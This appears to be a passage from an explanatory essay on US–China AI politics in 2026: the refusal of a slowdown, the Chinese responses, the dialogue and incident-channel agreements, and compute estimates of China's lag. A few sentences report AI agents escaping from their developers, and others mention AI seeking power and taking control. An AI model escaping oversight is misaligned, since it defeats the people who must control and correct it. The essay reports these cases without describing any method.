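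Britain and the United States then renamed their AI safety institutes, dropping the word "safety", which had become politically awkward. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous abilities, and the American one also began to assess Chinese models as competitors.

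At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India put development and wider access to AI first. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. More countries signed than at Bletchley, but they committed to less on the dangers that had led Sunak to call the first summit.

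### Why Washington refused to slow down

Trump's main reason for rejecting an AI slowdown in September 2026 was China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called the companies' concerns "a hoax", said robots would not take over the world, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a clever president. He did allow that "we can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the more moderate argument that rushed rules could help China, but he wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

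The argument about China is independent of the claim that AI isn't dangerous. If robots cannot take over, a slowdown is pointless whatever China does. But if they can, building them before China does may not help, because an American loss of control would be a disaster, as would a Chinese victory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, made the first argument most strongly. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). But a week later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In October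 he criticised alarmism without solutions and said AI companies must own their risks, while offering China a system of warnings about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He held that the two countries could share warnings as long as neither had to slow down.

Before it dismissed the companies' warnings in September, the administration had also shown that it could stop an American model on safety grounds. In June it briefly restricted Anthropic's models because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law, which it had for dealing with rivals, because no law on AI safety existed, as Garekar notes.

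### What do Chinese officials and scientists think?

China's government also rejected Amodei's proposal. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese report by 吴 and 曹 (2026), *散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, says he criticised the spread of "threat narratives", which is milder than the English. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* says Beijing described the appeal as coming from a "Cold War playbook", but the remarks it quotes from Guo don't include that phrase.

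The charge of Cold War tactics has some basis. Amodei's essay had called for a slowdown, and for tighter controls on chips so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) presents Guo's reply as a response to that part of the essay. To the Chinese government, this looked like a request to accept second place. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose lead was shrinking (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In the same article, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power and will pursue his own agenda.

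Chinese officials have also acknowledged the danger. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that lists AI seeking power and trying to take control from people among possible future risks. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that drivers cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. China also requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, although these rules are mainly about political content. With such powers, the Chinese government could make its companies slow down more easily than the American government could.

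Several leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Hinton and Bengio at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 and called for "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 extinction statement and warned the UN Security Council of the same risk that July.

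Other Chinese experts think these dangers are remote, or suspect that warnings about them serve to hold China back. According to a common Chinese saying, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, which is close to Bessent's view of America. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected further American controls would make Chinese companies self-sufficient. A centre at Fudan University (2026), however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Chinese scientists speak in public under political constraints, so it is hard to know how many privately share Yao's fears. Their published disagreements resemble the Western ones and do not support the idea that nobody in China would take a slowdown seriously.

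### What did the two governments write down?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the Beijing summit in May, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had held one such meeting under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that the September summit in Washington had produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout.

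Neither text commits anyone to changing how they build AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said what each side would have to tell the other. If another group of agents escaped as OpenAI's did in the summer, either government could decide that it was not serious enough for a call. A channel is still useful in a crisis, because a government under attack by rogue agents might otherwise blame its rival.

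On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in "The AI arms race has a new front" (2026). At the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement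 from the talks.

| | Who put it in writing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits (September)** | Both governments | What the talks should achieve |
| **Channel for AI incidents (September)** | Both governments | What counts as an incident |
| **AI always under human control (November)** | China, as a statement by Xi | How to ensure it |
| **"Minimum guardrails" (November)** | Neither; news reports say both leaders agreed to them | What they are |
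| **Humans involved in military decisions (November)** | Neither; Bessent announced it | How it would work |

In the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, and Trump asks for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, that people rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that promise in its written account. Bessent's version covers far more, but either side could later deny having agreed to it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Even a binding version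 would not prevent a company's AI agents from escaping during a test.

Other governments tried to act without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. Kratsios had already written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

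### Would a pause hand China the lead?

Whether a pause would give China the lead depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long the pause lasts, and how fast China can advance without an American model to follow. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If that is still right and China keeps going at full speed, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China drew level. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and on these assumptions a delay that long would let China overtake the United States.

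But China would probably not keep up its speed. Catching up is easier than leading, since Chinese developers can study American models and train their own on those models' answers. China also has far less computing power. In 2025 Epoch's researchers found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify and China had 15%, though their data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. On 6 November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

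If these handicaps cut China's speed by a fifth while American companies worked at half speed, the gap would close by 0.3 months each month. The lead would last

7 / (0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 23 months,

and the United States would have gained almost a year for safety work. The one-fifth is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. One site is also a poor measure of a whole country, because Chinese companies can spread their work over many smaller sites or rent capacity abroad. DeepSeek showed how far better methods can make up for fewer chips. On the other hand, if AI takes over AI research, the number of chips will limit how many automated researchers a country can run, and America's advantage in computing power will matter more.

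A long halt by the United States alone would probably hand China the lead, but the claim that any slowdown would do so is too strong. The administration's statements on this are somewhat inconsistent. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States has room for some caution and time to negotiate before its lead runs out.

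An agreement with China would remove the time limit, but each side would have to check that the other was complying. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that this could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to count the chips and check what they were computing. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that the two governments had not yet agreed which models to test or how.
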